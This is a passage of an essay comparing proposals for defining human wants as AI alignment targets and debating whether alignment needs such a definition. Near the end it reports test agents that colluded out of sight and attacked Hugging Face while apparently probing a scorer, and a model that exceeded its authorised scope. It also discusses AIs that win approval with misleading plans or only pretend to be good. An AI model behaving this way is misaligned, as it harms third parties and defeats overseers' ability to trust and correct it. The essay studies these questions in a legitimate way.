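In Ku's proposal, the brains are already identified in the AI's causal model, whereas in Vanessa Kosoy's the AI also tries to find the person. Kosoy asks whether a person's inputs and outputs are the light on the retina and the contractions of the muscles, or the electrical activity at the surface of the brain or the cortex. Kosoy also asks whether the person's inner monologue is one of them. As in the keyboard problem, if an engineer attaches sensors to the person's muscles, the AI may learn to refer to the sensors instead.

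She answers by treating the person as a program that the universe runs. This requires a theory of when the universe runs a program, which she set out in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021). "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent considers a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst of them.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains the theory and two problems with the Cartesian alternative. A Cartesian agent describes the world through its own actions and observations, so it gives too much probability to strange hypotheses about its observations, such as that a constant of physics will double if every pixel in its camera turns the same colour. For a physicalist agent, the camera is an ordinary object with a very long physical description, which makes the hypothesis complicated and so improbable. Each Cartesian agent also defines its rewards over its own inputs,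 so it is hard to say when an AI wants the same thing as its user. Physicalist agents all define their rewards over the same kind of thing, computations.

Suppose we care about two computations. One is 7 × 9, and the other is exactly how a certain man's brain would respond to surgery while he is awake. A computational universe γ is a list of answers, one for each computation, and Γ is the set of all such lists. For any physical history, α is the set of lists compatible with it.

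If someone has worked out 7 × 9, every list in α gives 63. If the surgeon has put the man to sleep, nothing in the world depends on how the man would have responded while awake, so α contains lists with different responses. If the man is awake during the operation, all the lists in α agree on his response, and the universe has run that computation. On this account, the rock warming in the sun doesn't run a program, because it would have warmed the same way whatever the program's output was.

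The agent's loss is a function of pairs (γ, α) in which γ belongs to α. A bridge transform takes beliefs about Γ and the physical histories Φ, and adds beliefs about which computations have run:

$$\mathrm{Br}:\ \square(\Gamma\times\Phi)\to\square(\Gamma\times 2^\Gamma\times\Phi)$$

Here □ is the agent's set of possible distributions, 2^Γ is the set of all subsets of Γ, and α is one of those subsets.

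### How to recognise an agent and its goal

Once the AI has a list of running programs, it has to find the agents among them. Kosoy tentatively defines how agentic a policy π is by

$$g(\pi)=\max_{U,\,M}\left[\min_{\pi'\,\text{at least as good as}\,\pi}K(\pi')-K(U,M)\right]$$

U is a goal, M determines the agent's prior beliefs, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The inner minimum finds the simplest policy that, given those beliefs, achieves U at least as well as the agent's policy π. So a goal gets a high score if it is simple to state but only a complex policy can achieve it as well as the agent does.

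For example, suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe the chess player's whole way of playing. This figure and the others in the table are made up.

| Goal we attribute to her | Shortest program that does at least as well | Goal and beliefs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win | 6,000 bits | 500 bits | 5,500 |
| To lose | 100 bits | 500 bits | −400 |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits | 0 |
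| Nothing, since all outcomes are equal | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 |

Almost any program can lose as often as the chess player does, so wanting to lose explains nothing about her skill. The last two goals correspond to the perfectly rational dieter and the indifferent one, which ordinary simplicity couldn't rule out. Kosoy's measure gives these goals no credit because it scores a goal only by the skill it explains. This relies on another normative assumption, that people want what they are good at getting. The assumption fits the chess player better than it fits someone who badly wants to sing in tune but can't.

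The 6,000-bit figure also depends on counting only programs that run in a reasonable time. Otherwise a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible game, and her skill would look trivial. Kosoy says the measure needs to be modified to account for computation.

Another difficulty is that the observer can infer a goal more or less perfectly only as the agent's score approaches infinity. But an agent with an infinite score already acts optimally, so the AI can't help her do better. For a real person, errors in the inferred goal might cancel whatever the AI gains by pursuing it more skilfully. Kosoy hopes that faster hardware, or the ability to run computations that the person can't, can give the AI enough of an advantage to outweigh these errors.

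### Choosing the right agent

The world contains many agents, including animals, other AIs and people who died long ago. In the first version of the proposal, called PreDCA, the AI looked for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing, and then tried to classify which of them were human. In the later version, the AI looks for an agent in a tight causal loop with itself. Suppose the AI starts up in a room where the user can see every character it prints and it can watch her through a camera. Early in the AI's history, no other agent both affects it and is affected by it so directly.

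Kosoy calls the whole proposal physicalist superimitation, because the AI imitates the user's goals but pursues them better than she does. For each hypothesis h about the universe, the AI would have to do the following:

1. Find all the agents.
2. Pick out the user, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. Infer her utility function U_h.

It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over all the hypotheses that remain:

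$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_h P(h)\,\mathbb{E}[U_h\mid h,\pi]$$

In a more elaborate version, the possible users bargain with each other over the policy. Both versions define only what the AI should achieve, and a real system would need a feasible way to approximate it.

The AI takes its goal from the user as she was before it began to influence her. It therefore gains nothing by drugging her to change what she wants. It also ignores any real change of mind she has after that point, unless the goal it inferred already allows for one. If a woman stops wanting to be a poet, the AI would take this into account only if her earlier self wanted to be able to stop.

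### Whether humans are physicalist agents

For several years, Kosoy considered the strongest objection to this theory to be what she called the monotonicity principle, under which a physicalist agent could want computations to run but couldn't want to prevent them. The principle arises because the original bridge transform always allows for the possibility that the universe has run more computations than the physical facts require. In the surgery example, it allows that the man's waking response has been computed even though he is asleep. An agent that plans for the worst and hates this outcome will expect it whatever the surgeon does, so it has no reason to ask for an anaesthetic.

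People want to prevent some things. Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew of meant "biting a strange philosophical bullet". *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes a fix that keeps only the largest sets α the physical facts allow. The fix therefore assumes that a computation hasn't run unless something in the world depends on it. Kosoy has since added a note to her agenda calling this solution seemingly satisfactory.

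Kosoy also doesn't know whether the AI should model the user as a physicalist agent or as a Cartesian one, which gives its own viewpoint a special place, and the repair doesn't settle this. The Cartesian model might be the better one, strange as that would be for an embedded human, because people may be physical parts of the world without reasoning as if they were.

Whether humans are treated as physicalist or Cartesian agents affects how well the AI resists attackers who simulate universes. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents who start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence will reach similar conclusions. If so, and if the user is such an agent, the AI won't accept a hypothesis about hidden simulators that the user would reject. Cartesian agents can start with similar beliefs and still disagree, because each refers to its own observations. If humans are Cartesian,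 Kosoy suggests an AI that privileges the user's viewpoint, though she had only sketched how to define one.

Others object that humans don't have utility functions. Kosoy replies that people who ask whether an AI is good for them already assume that they have roughly definite values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which physicists use although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. If people consist of several agents, she thinks those agents may cooperate well enough to count as one. She prefers to understand the simple model before complicating it.

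This defends using the model, but it doesn't show that the model yields a unique set of values. The sun's centre of mass hardly moves if its edge is vague by a few kilometres, but a slightly different way of modelling the man with the clicker game could change whether an AI helps him play or sends him to bed.

Since 2023, Kosoy has renamed the proposal computational superimitation and the physicalism formal computational realism. Her group, CORAL, had two people and had spent about $400,000 in the previous year when it asked for money to hire a third researcher in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*. The request raised nothing. The papers that Kosoy announced in 2025 were about the underlying theory of learning. The 2023 agenda placed superimitation itself at the informal stage, which comes before a toy model.

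Kosoy hopes that her group will build a superintelligent AI on some version of it. She says this should happen only after much more theoretical work and tests on small models, and only once other projects are about to build unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause. She would support a global moratorium that bound her own group, but without a moratorium she doesn't promise to wait for a worldwide academic consensus. A reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* thinks the open problems may suit future automated researchers, who will need something worthwhile to work on.

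### Adding up partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who proved the theorem about planners and rewards with Mindermann, assumes in his 2019 research agenda that people have many small preferences rather than one hidden goal. He assumes that these preferences conflict, change and leave most questions open, and that any utility function has to be put together from them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the inference of preferences, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of synthesis.

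The definition starts from what Armstrong calls partial preferences. When a woman wonders whether to call her mother, she imagines two situations that differ in a few respects, and one of them seems better. Her mental model holds the rest of the world fixed or ignores it, so she doesn't compare two complete histories of the universe. The normative assumption is that these inner comparisons show what she wants. This assumption is much weaker than a full theory of human error, but it counts against interpreting the dieter as anti-rational, because an anti-rational dieter would have to imagine losing weight as the worse outcome.

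The AI then gives each partial preference i a utility function u_i and a weight w_i, based on how strongly she holds it. In the simplest form of the synthesis, it adds them up:

$$U=\sum_i w_i\,u_i$$

Some preferences are about other preferences, and these can change the weights. Armstrong also treats preferences about what kind of person to be separately from preferences about the rest of the world. When a person's preferences don't determine how to resolve a conflict, the rules supply a default.

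To apply this to the drinker, suppose her wish to be uninhibited on Friday has a weight of 5 and her wish to avoid regret on Saturday has a weight of 4, so the AI orders the wine. She also wishes she cared less about what other people think. If her wish to drink comes from her friends' influence, the AI might halve its weight to 2.5 and not order the wine. But her regret also comes from social pressure. If the AI halves that weight too, it falls to 2, and the AI orders the wine after all. The result depends on how far the AI traces other people's influence, and her wish to care less doesn't determine how far that should be.

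Armstrong accepts some arbitrariness of this kind. He wants an adequate utility function that avoids disasters, and doubts that there is a uniquely correct one. When a questioner asked how an AI could aim at the result of such a complicated process, he compared it to full Bayesian reasoning, which real systems can't carry out but can approximate. The same questioner asked how we could be confident that the process captures what people care about. Much of the agenda is an argument that it does, made mostly through examples, and the agenda's rules are no more certain than our judgments about those examples.

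He also keeps the AI close to preferences people already have. The AI may ask what someone would think after a brief explanation, but he is wary of long chains of hypothetical questions, because a clever questioner can lead a person to almost any conclusion. This is the main difference between his agenda and Christiano's room. Armstrong later co-founded the company Aligned AI and turned to a narrower problem he calls concept extrapolation, or how an AI should extend a concept from its training to new situations.

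### Why listen to an ideal self?

Long before anyone wanted to program an AI this way, philosophers discussed the theory that what is good for a person is what an ideally informed version of her would want for her. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel argued that no such version of a person could exist. To compare two lives, she would have to know what each is like from the inside. But part of the experience of an Amish life is never having known any other. She can't have that experience if she remembers living as a film star in Los Angeles, and if she forgets Los Angeles, she can't compare the two lives while she is living the Amish one.

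She might live each life in turn, forgetting the others, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would produce a sound judgment, because the memories might affect each other and their order might matter. He also worried that the adviser might see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and wish her dead.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that the fully informed version of a person might be someone else in every way that matters, because taking in so much information would change her character. A shy woman has little reason to follow a bold woman's advice just because they once shared a body. Defenders reply that the adviser says what the shy woman should want as she is, not what the adviser wants for herself. That helps with ordinary advice, but if the adviser no longer cares about what the shy woman cares about, it is unclear why the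 advice would have any authority over her.

These objections are strongest against a single, perfectly informed adviser. Christiano's room could hold many copies of the woman who each have part of the information and share what they know, so none of them would need to have lived every life. But somebody has to decide how many copies there are, what they learn first, and how they settle disagreements.

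Wei Dai argues that there is no canonical way to make a human wiser. A person given more time, a better memory, a quicker mind or better arguments might reach a different conclusion in each case. A simple model shows why it isn't enough for the person's views to settle down. Suppose she has two moral outlooks with one point each. Each new argument she finds adds a point to one of them, and the chance that it favours an outlook equals that outlook's current share of the points.

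Her views become steadier as she thinks, because each new argument changes the shares by less. But the first outlook's share could settle at any value between 0 and 1, all equally likely. A thousand copies of her would each reach a stable view, but those views would differ. Yudkowsky's rule of acting only where the copies agree would leave the AI little to do. Averaging their utility functions would produce an answer that hardly any of them had reached.

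Real moral arguments may not work as they do in the model. Some are better than others, which may lead careful thinkers to converge. The model shows only that an AI that watches one copy settle hasn't learned that the others would agree.

Armstrong's agenda avoids some of this by limiting how far the AI extrapolates, but the AI may then preserve moral mistakes. For example, an AI that served the existing wants of ancient Athenian citizens would have helped them keep their slaves.

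### Four cases

The four proposals do best on different examples, as the table shows. No one has run any of them on a person, so the entries are what seems to follow from the definitions.

Two entries need explanation. A cat sitting beside the operator also sees the screen and appears on the camera. If it counts as an agent in the same tight loop, Kosoy's AI would find two users and discard the true hypothesis. Her proposal also gives a surprising result for the man who believes in ghosts. If people are programs, his grandmother's program has stopped running, but an AI might run it again and make her happy. This would be much closer to what he wanted than quiet radiators, though he might still be horrified.

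| Proposal | The cat on the keyboard | The losing chess player | The believer in ghosts | The deliberate drinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Fails if the record is typing, since the model may include the cat | Passes, because she can review the game in the room | He decides for himself after learning there are no ghosts | Depends on whom the engineer records, and on what she decides in the room |
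| Ku | Passes, given a causal model with the brains marked | Passes if the algorithm shows that she was trying to win | Depends on whether "ghost" means the cause of the knocking | Follows her standards for what to value, even if her friends shaped them |
| Kosoy | Passes unless the cat also counts as a user | Passes if the measure allows for limited computation | Might run a simulation of his grandmother | Assumes that one utility function covers Friday and Saturday |
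| Armstrong | Passes if the AI can read her mental models and not only her typing | Passes, because she imagines winning as better | Needs a rule for preferences about things that don't exist | Depends on the weights and on the default rules |

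## Whether alignment needs such a definition

Companies train and release AI systems without using any of these four definitions. If alignment needs one, that should worry us, because nobody is close to having it. Otherwise, engineers can leave the hardest questions about wants to philosophers, as people do when they hire human assistants.

We can put together a case for needing a definition from Demski and Garrabrant's survey and from *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*. It has four premises:

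- An AI that optimises hard for what people want needs a target that picks out those wants.
- If the target is slightly wrong, strong optimisation produces very bad results.
- Engineers can't repair a wrong target by listing exceptions, because they will never finish the list.
- A theory of embedded agents would supply the right target.

Wentworth expected the theory to bring insight into human values, but he never claimed this much. Even if all four of the argument's premises are true, alignment doesn't need the theory if something else can supply the target, and several critics think something else can.

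### Searching too hard

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. This can happen even to a very accurate measure.

Suppose a woman asks her AI to arrange care for her elderly mother. The AI generates plans at random, predicts the score she would give a one-page summary of each, and picks the plan with the highest score. For 999,999 plans in a million, her score equals the plan's actual value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. She would give the remaining plan's summary an 11 because it is so appealing, but the plan would leave her mother sedated and alone, which is worth −100.

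| Plans the AI considers | Chance that at least one is misleading | Average value of the plan it picks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | −0.5 |
| 10 million | Over 99.99% | −100 |

At first, the mother gets better care when the AI considers more plans, so an engineer who tested it with ten plans and then with a thousand would have good reason to let it consider even more. But as one reader of Charlie Steiner's posts pointed out, the best-scoring options tend to be unlike the ones anyone has checked the measure on.

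The harm depends on how hard the AI optimises, though. A critic of Jessica Taylor's account of why alignment is difficult regards the problem as a kind of overfitting (learning the quirks of the data instead of the underlying pattern) and thinks engineers already have standard ways to deal with it. An AI could keep track of how unsure it is about its goal and act cautiously instead of maximising.

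For example, the AI could consider ten million plans and choose at random from the 100,000 with the highest scores. Only about ten of those are misleading, so the chance of picking one is 1 in 10,000, and the average value is 9.9 again. This is a great improvement, but after 10,000 such choices, the AI has a 63% chance of having made at least one terrible one. The method also relies on misleading plans being rare among those that score well. An AI that designs its plans to score well, instead of generating them at random, may produce many misleading ones.

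### Adding exceptions

The engineer could instead add a filter that catches 99% of the misleading plans. With ten million plans, the chance that one gets through falls from near certainty to 9.5%. With a billion plans, it is again near certainty. Each filter like this lets the AI search a hundred times as many plans at the same risk, so whether the filters are good enough depends on how quickly the AI's abilities grow.

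One reader of Wentworth's post gave a physical reason to expect that the gaps will never fully close. In a physically universal world, someone who arranges the surroundings of a region in the right way can turn its contents into anything. Such a world can't contain a perfect wall, so no case around a keyboard or a brain could keep out every influence forever. The reader considered it only semi-plausible that our universe is like this. Even if it is, an imperfect wall can still be useful.

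People rarely spell out every condition of a request. Someone who asks a guest to clear the table doesn't add that the plates shouldn't be broken. She relies on the guest's common sense, and Rohin Shah expected AI systems to have common sense too.

### Shah and Wentworth on common sense

In his exchange with Wentworth, which began in December 2019, Shah argued that engineers will build systems with common sense because useful tasks require it. For example, if someone says "they gave me a million packets of hot sauce", a system will better predict how many packets are in the bag if it has learned that people exaggerate. Toddlers often take things too literally, which suggests that children learn common sense, and Shah saw no obvious reason why a machine couldn't learn it too.

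He added that being wrong about this would hardly worry him more, because if machine learning couldn't produce common sense, he would mainly conclude that it couldn't produce AI capable of transforming the world either.

Shah thought common sense would deal with most or all of the difficulties that come from people being embedded, but that it would leave two other problems. Engineers would have to get the AI to use its common sense when it interprets instructions. He thought giving instructions in ordinary language might be enough, as it is with human assistants. They would also have to make sure that the AI wasn't trying to deceive them. He thought people could recognise deception in the cases that actually came up, though he didn't expect a definition of it that would let anyone prove theorems.

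Wentworth replied that people know how to solve these problems but don't know how to put that knowledge into a machine. He later made the narrower claim that the parts of common sense that are useful for almost any goal aren't enough for handling human values.

The woman who drinks on Fridays shows what he may have had in mind. An AI that books her taxis does better if it can predict that she will drink and regret it. It doesn't need to know whether her regret should count for more than her wish to drink. People's judgments about such cases are also predictable. An AI that has learned a lot about people can predict that most of her friends would order her the wine and take away her car keys. Where her friends would disagree, common sense gives the AI no answer, but the proposed definitions also give different answers.

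Shah and Wentworth ended up agreeing that training might produce a system that predicts what people would really think of its actions, and that this might be good enough in practice without being robust to arbitrary increases in capability. If so, the premise that only a theory can close the gaps might be false for the first systems people build but true for much more capable ones.

### Whether there is one target to find

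Steiner disputes the first premise because he doesn't think people have a single set of wants that a target could pick out. He compares people to a thermostat that turns on the furnace whenever the house is too cold. We might say it wants the whole house to be warm. But if someone blocks the vents to the upstairs rooms, the thermostat does nothing about them and behaves as if it wanted only the downstairs to be warm. Steiner thinks it would be a mistake to ask which of these it *really* wants. We can describe the thermostat in a way that predicts what it does in both cases, but that description will be more about voltages than wants.

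In the environment where humans evolved, Steiner would have behaved like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If offered Doritos, he behaves like someone who wants whatever tastes good. If someone pumps heroin into his brain, we can predict his behavior best from anatomy and chemistry. Each description works in some environments, but he denies that his true values exist at any one of these levels of description.

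A commenter thought this position undermined itself. When Steiner says it would be bad to build an AI on a false theory of human wants, "bad" presumably means that doing so wouldn't lead to what people want. Steiner replied that he does want things in the ordinary sense, in which talk of wants helps us predict people. He denies only that there is one privileged way to get from someone's physical state to what they want.

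The commenter also pointed out that we can predict a lot by describing people as wanting things. A weak chess player can't predict Garry Kasparov's moves, but she can predict that he will beat a randomly chosen opponent, because he wants to win and is good at it. This is a good reason to keep describing people this way, but it doesn't show that there is only one good description. The commenter ended up largely agreeing with Steiner about that.

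In *The AI is the model*, Steiner explains why he gave up looking for a separate object, like a utility function, that an engineer could extract from people and plug into an AI. To understand that he wants to go to the gym, an AI that represents the world as atoms has to recognise him, "go" and "gym", so it needs a model of much of the world as he sees it. The utility function would also have to cover whole histories of the world, because people care about things like change and duration. Even if we described each day by twenty yes-or-no facts, a single year would have about 10^2,197 possible histories, so the AI would have to use a compressed version. Steiner thinks this version would be more or less the entire AI.

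He suggests that an AI should learn from people how they model each other, and describe their desires the way they would want them described. This would suit the man with the clicker game, who could ask the AI to treat his late-night playing as a lapse. But he might describe himself differently at midnight, and the AI would have to decide which description to use.

If Steiner is right, even a perfect theory of embedded agents couldn't identify a single true set of wants for a person. It could still help an engineer choose a good description, and Stuart Armstrong already accepts in his research agenda that more than one result would be adequate. Steiner keeps the premise about strong optimisation, because he expects any AI's account of what people want to be at risk when the AI optimises for it over a vast range of possible environments.

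### Aiming at something other than people's wants

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should be aligned with norms that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, rather than with what a person wants, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. For example, an AI that does someone's taxes would follow the norms for a good accountant. It would file an accurate return on time and tell the client about doubtful deductions. It wouldn't need to know whether she would still want the money after long reflection.

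This also avoids some of the conflicts within a person. A human assistant doesn't lock away her employer's phone at eleven unless he has asked her to, and an AI that follows the same practice doesn't have to decide which part of the man is right about his game.

However, the norms for accountants developed among people who couldn't predict a client's every reaction or easily change what she wants. The rule against manipulating clients works because people roughly agree on what manipulation is when another person does it. A far more capable AI could find ways to influence a client that nobody had thought to prohibit. It would need either a clearer idea of which influences leave her choice her own, or enough common sense to extend the rule the way people would want.

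Others would have the AI follow instructions. A commenter on Taylor's account thought it highly unlikely that anyone would launch the first very capable AI with human flourishing as its goal. In the commenter's view, the sensible thing is to build an AI that tries to do what its developers mean and checks with them when the stakes are high or the meaning is unclear. The developers wouldn't need a precise definition of "what we mean", because they could adjust their instructions whenever the AI asked a question. A related aim is corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down.

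This would postpone most of the hard questions about values, including how to resolve conflicts between people. It would also lower the standard the target has to meet. If the woman asks for a care home "near me" and the AI looks for one within walking distance, she can tell it that she meant a short drive. If the AI were a maximiser that never listened to her again, the engineer would have to get this right the first time.

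Checking with her is less useful if the AI picks its plans to win her approval. The misleading plan had the most appealing summary, so she would approve it. For the check to work, the AI has to be trying to inform her, and training it on her approval doesn't necessarily teach it to do that. The AI also has to know whose instructions to follow. Banks identify their customers without a theory of agency, and the same methods are enough for an AI that can't get around them. So these alternatives still need a target, but a much less ambitious one, at least while people can still notice and correct the AI's mistakes.

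### Values inside language models

Taylor's critic answered the demand for a definition more directly, arguing that a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing already represents human values among its concepts, so further training only has to give them priority. The critic saw this as an instance of a general lesson from machine learning: when engineers can't fully specify something, they can train a system on a broader task that requires it and then specialise the system.

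Taylor answered with her distinction between what people say they value and what the optimisers in their brains pursue. She thought people who know what they want would have reasons not to let an AI that optimises for human approval control the future.

Their disagreement depends partly on where values come from. Another critic argued that humans can't have many built-in values, because they have included both Jains, who try to harm no living thing, and the Mongols of Genghis Khan's time. If people learn most of their values from those around them, examples should be enough to teach an AI too. Taylor thought that children learn what they are supposed to say about values but also start with a built-in sense of what to aim for.

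Taylor is right that people misreport what they want, but human writing also describes them doing so, in novels about characters who deceive themselves and in complaints about friends who never do what they say they will. A model that has learned from all this may be able to predict when someone's words and aims will differ, but that doesn't mean it will serve the aims. When the dinner guest asks for a second helping that he doesn't want, the AI has to decide whether to fill his plate, and he may be willing to eat it for the sake of his host's good opinion.

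The critics have therefore weakened the premise that only a theory could supply the target, since a trained model may already contain a usable one. But they haven't shown that training makes the model pursue that target. A common reply is that a superintelligent AI was always going to understand human values, and the danger was that it wouldn't care about them.

### Evidence from recent systems

Shah presented his view as an empirical prediction, so we can compare it with what has happened since. He predicted both that AI systems would understand what people mean and that they would act on that understanding when people gave them instructions.

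The first has held up well. According to *alignment is proven tractable*, much of the earlier thinking about AI risk assumed that nobody could convey what they meant to a computer, and this is no longer true. Language models can reliably infer which of several possible meanings someone intended, and they often ask when they aren't sure. The source is a forum post offering an opinion rather than a measurement, and it calls the problem tractable, not solved, but anyone can test the claim on everyday requests. This ability counts against Wentworth's 2019 expectation that engineers would need a theoretical breakthrough before they could point a system at common sense.

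The evidence on the second forecast is much more mixed. In one serious failure in July 2026, agents taking a test of their hacking abilities broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, which tests what AI systems can do, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

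This supports the premise that strong optimisation exposes flaws in a target. The scorer was a proxy for what the testers wanted to know, and if METR is right about the motive, very capable agents attacked another company to learn about it. But the case gives little support to the premise that a theory of embedded agents would supply a better target. The testers didn't need a theory of human values to know that they didn't want anyone to attack Hugging Face, and agents that could organise the attack could presumably have worked this out too. (Hacking was part of their task, though, so they had to distinguish permitted targets from forbidden ones, which is harder than knowing that hacking is wrong.)

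*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This bears on the proposals to aim at instructions or at the norms for a role, since staying within one's authority is among the most basic norms for any assistant. An engineer can often state in a paragraph what an AI may do. If a capable model exceeds those limits, a definition of what people want deep down wouldn't have prevented it.

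The company found the fault before the public release, as people who favour correctable AI hope will happen. The Hugging Face case is less reassuring, because the attack took place on 11–13 July and OpenAI didn't trace it to its own agents until 20 July. Shah had hoped that people could detect deception in any case that actually arose, but we can't tell from either incident how many cases people miss.

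Shah's prediction therefore seems right about understanding and too optimistic about motivation. Neither incident shows how often ordinary instructions go wrong, and an AI has little to gain by exceeding most requests. But the failures occurred in tests of highly capable systems, and Shah and Wentworth had both expected the approach to become less reliable for such systems.

### Relying on a trained character

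Language models often behave like sensible assistants, possibly because they imitate sensible people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a language model as learning to simulate many characters from its training text, with later training bringing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, engineers don't have to define good behaviour from scratch, because they can select a character who already behaves well.

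Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts this picture as roughly true but argues that it won't give us a safe superintelligence. Bostock imagines a robot making coffee that finds a baby in its way. A friendly character makes the system less likely to think of kicking the baby aside, and makes it reject that plan if it comes up. This works because human writing contains plenty of information about how kind people treat babies.

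But the training text contains no examples of a kind superintelligence. Bostock asks what a virtuous character would think about "plorking humanity's greenge", made-up words for a choice that only a superintelligence would understand. The system would have to extrapolate, and the result would depend on how it had become superintelligent. Bostock expects systems to get there mostly through huge amounts of practice on problems with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics. People revise their values differently as they learn, so Bostock doubts that the two processes would arrive at the same values.

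Natural latents don't solve this problem, according to Bostock, because the theorem about them requires two agents to predict the world equally well, and a superintelligence would predict it better than we do.

One objection from commenters on the essay was that humans who made themselves superintelligent would have no examples to follow either, so it isn't fair to compare AI training with some unspecified ideal way of growing up. Choosing embryos for intelligence seems fairly safe but can go only so far, while augmenting adult brains might change people's values the way training changes an AI's.

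The same commenter, or another, doubted that a model's motives would suddenly change when it became superintelligent. The commenter thought that the motives strengthened by training would mostly persist, and that the danger was a character who only pretended to be good and would stop once it had enough power. If so, engineers would need a way to tell whether present systems are really good or only pretending, which is a different task from defining human values.

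A third objection was that learning to do well on short tasks doesn't seem to determine what a model wants for the distant future. The commenter suspected that engineers could train an extremely strong programming model to pursue many different visions of the future without making it worse at programming. If so, the practice might not change the character's values. Bostock shows that those values could diverge from ours, but doesn't estimate how far.

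*Taking the Training Wheels Off* proposes a way to find out how much present alignment methods depend on good characters in the training text. Researchers would train a model on as much misaligned writing as possible and then try to align it. They couldn't remove every decent character from the text, but if the usual methods worked much less well on this model, that would suggest today's chatbots behave well largely because they have good characters to copy. The proposal is still an early idea without experimental results.

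If Bostock's case is right, it supports the premise that a target has to survive strong optimisation. It gives less support to the search for a definition, because Bostock thinks human values are extremely complex and doesn't expect the messy way people learn them to produce a simple utility function.

Another commenter suggested building AIs that do safety research at a human level and going no further. The training text contains plenty of writing by human researchers for these AIs to imitate, so Bostock's objection wouldn't apply to them, and people could leave aligning a superintelligence to a large number of them. The AIs might produce the definition that human researchers have been unable to finish. But if the AIs were trying to get a high score from the people who judged their work, those people would need to tell a correct definition from one that merely convinced them.
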